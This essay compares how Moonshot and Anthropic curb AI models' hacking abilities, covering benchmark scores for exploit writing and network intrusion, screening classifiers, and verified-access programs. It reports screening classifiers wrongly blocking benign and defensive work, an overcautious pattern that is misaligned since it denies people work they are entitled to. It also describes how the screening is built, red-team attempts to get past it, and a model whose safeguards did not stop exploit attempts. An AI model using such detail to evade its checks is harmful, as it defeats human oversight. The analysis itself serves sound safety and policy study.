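ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a fairly modest aim. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from one task ahead of DeepSeek's open model to one task behind it, so the company can say the release added no cyber capability beyond what people could already download. Moonshot also argues that open models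 help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody has checked in years.

That standard is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the danger grow at the pace of the rest of the industry. A model that writes working exploits for four in five of these flaws isn't safe in an absolute sense.

### Anthropic's Opus models

Claude Opus is Anthropic's line of general-purpose models, which are less capable than its Mythos models. In the launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, which means lowering them while leaving other abilities alone. The post does not describe the method or its effect, but it reports clear gains over Opus 4.6 in software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks.

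The security blogger jcmunera reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, scored 83.1%. Without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way, we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap came from holding back cyber training and how much from Mythos Preview being the better model.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and withheld cyber-focused training from both, Quartz (2026) reports. Their hacking abilities still rose. Without its safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, according to its system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks). It was still far behind Mythos Preview. In R&D World's comparison of the two on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working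 exploits for 70.8% and Opus 4.8 for 8.8%.

Opus 5 followed on 24 July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", a narrower claim than Moonshot's. It concerns which tasks Anthropic trained the model on, and the card does not claim that Anthropic removed writing about security from the pretraining data. That data presumably included the same manuals and forum threads as any other large model's.

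Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the safeguards off. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 entry points into open-source programs and has to find a flaw and then exploit it, with no hint of where the flaw is. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier model had found and has to produce an exploit. ExploitBench is the same set of Chrome flaws that the two governments used. CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks.

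| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: flaw found (% of targets) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success (% of attempts) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Firefox: working exploits (% of attempts) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

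Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was worse at turning them into exploits. The often-quoted count of 4 complete exploits for Opus 5 against 13 for Mythos 5 is weak evidence by itself, because both models rarely produced one (0.5% and 1.6% of targets). The Firefox result is much stronger evidence, with 250 attempts per model, but it only measures exploiting, because the test gives the model the crashes at the start. Anthropic nevertheless also reads it as showing that Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5.

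Anthropic gave neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 any special cyber training, yet the rate of working Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% for Opus 4.8 to 52.4% for Opus 5, as the first two columns show. Holding back the training may have slowed the growth of this ability, but it didn't stop it.

### Does hacking skill come from general coding skill?

Anthropic writes that whatever cyber skill Opus 5 has "likely comes from general improvements in capability", and it says much the same about Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Neither model had targeted cyber training. Better engineering skill seems to bring better hacking skill, at least among Anthropic's models. Opus 5 scored 44.4% on FrontierBench, a set of hard engineering and science tasks done at the command line, and Sonnet 5 scored 17%. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Sonnet 5 produced none.

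A plausible mechanism is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same steps as fixing one. In both cases, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what happens with inputs nobody planned for, run a test, look at the result and try again. This is roughly the general skill described at the start, and training on ordinary coding tasks strengthens it even if the word "security" never appears.

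However, Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, even though it is comparable on many ordinary tests and ahead on some. This suggests that general coding skill isn't all that matters, and several things might explain the difference.

The first possible explanation, which Anthropic offers, is lack of practice. Programmers look for bugs every day, so a model trained on normal coding work will get good at finding them, but hardly anyone builds exploits as part of normal work. Withholding cyber tasks would then hurt exploitation much more than discovery, which fits the results in the table.

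Mythos 5 may also be a larger model. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the gap only partly to the missing training and describes Mythos 5 as a big model that is good at chaining many exploits together. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the size or architecture of Opus 5, so nobody outside the company can check whether Mythos 5 is larger.

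The tests could exaggerate the difference between finding and exploiting as well. If about a fifth of the OSS-Fuzz targets are too hard for any current model, two models of quite different ability could both end up near 80%. Exploits have the opposite problem, because they take many steps and small differences multiply. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 turned 131 of its 218 partial successes into working exploits, or 60%, while Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225, or 98%. Suppose that this last stretch takes ten steps, each with the same chance of going right. Then

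success per step = (share converted)^(1/10)

which gives 95.0% for Opus 5 and 99.8% for Mythos 5. Ten is an invented number, but the point doesn't depend on it much. A modest difference in reliability, of a kind that might come from size or from any sort of training, is enough to produce a large gap in finished exploits.

To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to train Opus 5 twice, with and without the cyber tasks, and publish both sets of scores. Moonshot made the same kind of comparison on a very small test and found a small difference.

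The gap lasted only two months. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test in the document. The summary of the cyber results omits the statement about training that appeared in the summary for Opus 5. Either Anthropic withheld cyber tasks again and general progress made up for it within two months, or the company has already changed its approach.

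### Exploits, networks and default settings

The tests in the table measure skill with exploits, mostly in browser engines and other programs that handle memory directly. None of them measures knowledge of default settings, so neither Moonshot's 9.5 points nor the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is an estimate of how much operational knowledge a developer can remove.

AISI's network tests are closer to system administration. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which an agent starts with access to one machine and must move through others to reach a goal, such as stealing particular data. The institute builds in weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Finding such weaknesses is a large part of an administrator's work in a security review.

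On these tests, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. In 8 of 10 attempts it finished "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model has finished a harder range, which adds antivirus software on every machine and switches off old, insecure protocols. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one step further than any model before it, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a third range, which simulates an industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

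Holding back cyber tasks was therefore associated with weaker exploit writing, but with little or no weakness in moving through a badly configured network. This would be expected if moving through such a network depends mainly on operational knowledge and general skill, which Anthropic had no reason to hold back. Kimi K3, which was much weaker at exploits, finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

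I would not draw broad conclusions from these numbers, because the networks were small, the path through them was planted, and nobody was defending them.

The agent could also look up facts on each machine it reached. AISI has not published a range result for K3.1 Pro, and one would help show whether Moonshot's removal affected this kind of work.

### Leaving the knowledge in and screening requests

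A company that hosts its model can leave the knowledge in the model and control how people use it. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example, because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with screening but does not make Mythos 5 generally available.

The screening on these models has two stages. A probe on the model's activations checks all traffic, and a second language model, trained to recognise harmful cyber requests, checks whatever the probe flags. Their combined results determine whether a request is blocked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* explains that in Anthropic's apps, blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

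Although Anthropic withheld the training from Opus 5, it judged the model close enough to Mythos 5 in some respects to still need safeguards like those of Fable 5. The one important exception is that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code for anyone who asks, though not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code usually maintain it, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

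Legitimate users pay for the mistakes. Anthropic ran FrontierBench with the screening on and counted how often it stepped in:

| Model | Calls flagged (%) | Attempts affected (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42 | 26 | 33.7 |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 4 | 44.4 |

The tasks are benign, so practically every flag was a false alarm. Not all of them were necessarily about hacking, since the benchmark includes computational biology and Anthropic screens for biological weapons too. Flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% by itself. If the affected attempts did as well as Opus 4.8 usually does, Fable 5's score on the rest was

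(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 ≈ 39%

and the screening cost it about five points. The true cost could be higher or lower, depending on how hard the flagged tasks were. Either way it is a measured loss on benign work, which is more than anyone has published for Moonshot's data removal.

When Opus 4.7 introduced automatic blocking, jcmunera warned that security practitioners would have legitimate work refused. Anthropic's own figures for Opus 5 suggest that the complaint was fair. In a sample of real security conversations, Opus 5 blocked far fewer of the purely defensive ones than Fable 5 did. The defensive category includes incident response and configuration management, which are ordinary jobs for a system administrator.

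Anthropic is still adjusting the trade-off between safety and false alarms. In September, it acknowledged that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 still blocked some benign uses, though with fewer false alarms than on Fable 5. For Opus 5.5, it chose a wider safety margin temporarily while it works on the false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that the cheaper Sonnet line now has cyber safeguards too, so more engineers will encounter them.

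Screening has advantages over removal. The developer can loosen it if it proves too strict, as Anthropic did between Fable 5 and Opus 5, without retraining the model. Screening can also take context into account, which removal can't. Three outside testing firms attacked Opus 5's screening, one of them for about 100 hours, and together completed only one of the harmful tasks. But screening works only while the developer controls the model. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

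Even good screening can do little about requests involving default settings. Anthropic aims to block skills that offer more to attackers than to defenders. Listing the services on a server or explaining where a program keeps its configuration doesn't fit that description, and a classifier that blocked such requests would make the model useless for administration. At most, screening could identify such a request as one step in a longer attack.

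### Verified access

To deal with the false alarms, Anthropic checks who is asking, through a Cyber Verification Program it started with Opus 4.7. The program is for people who do vulnerability research, penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission) and similar work. With Opus 5, approved defenders can have the blocks lifted for finding and verifying flaws, and companies can apply to use the model for penetration testing.

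Vetting users directly addresses the problem that the same commands can serve a repair or a break-in, because it involves checking who the user is and leaves the model's knowledge intact. But applicants have to prove what they do, some legitimate users won't bother or won't qualify, and the wrong person can still gain control of an approved account. Users can also lose access to a hosted model, as happened in June when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time because of the Trump administration's concerns about foreign users.

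Verifying users is practical for exploit work because relatively few people need to do it. But nearly everyone who runs a server uses operational knowledge, including hobbyists, so restricting it to verified users would mean vetting most of the world's engineers.
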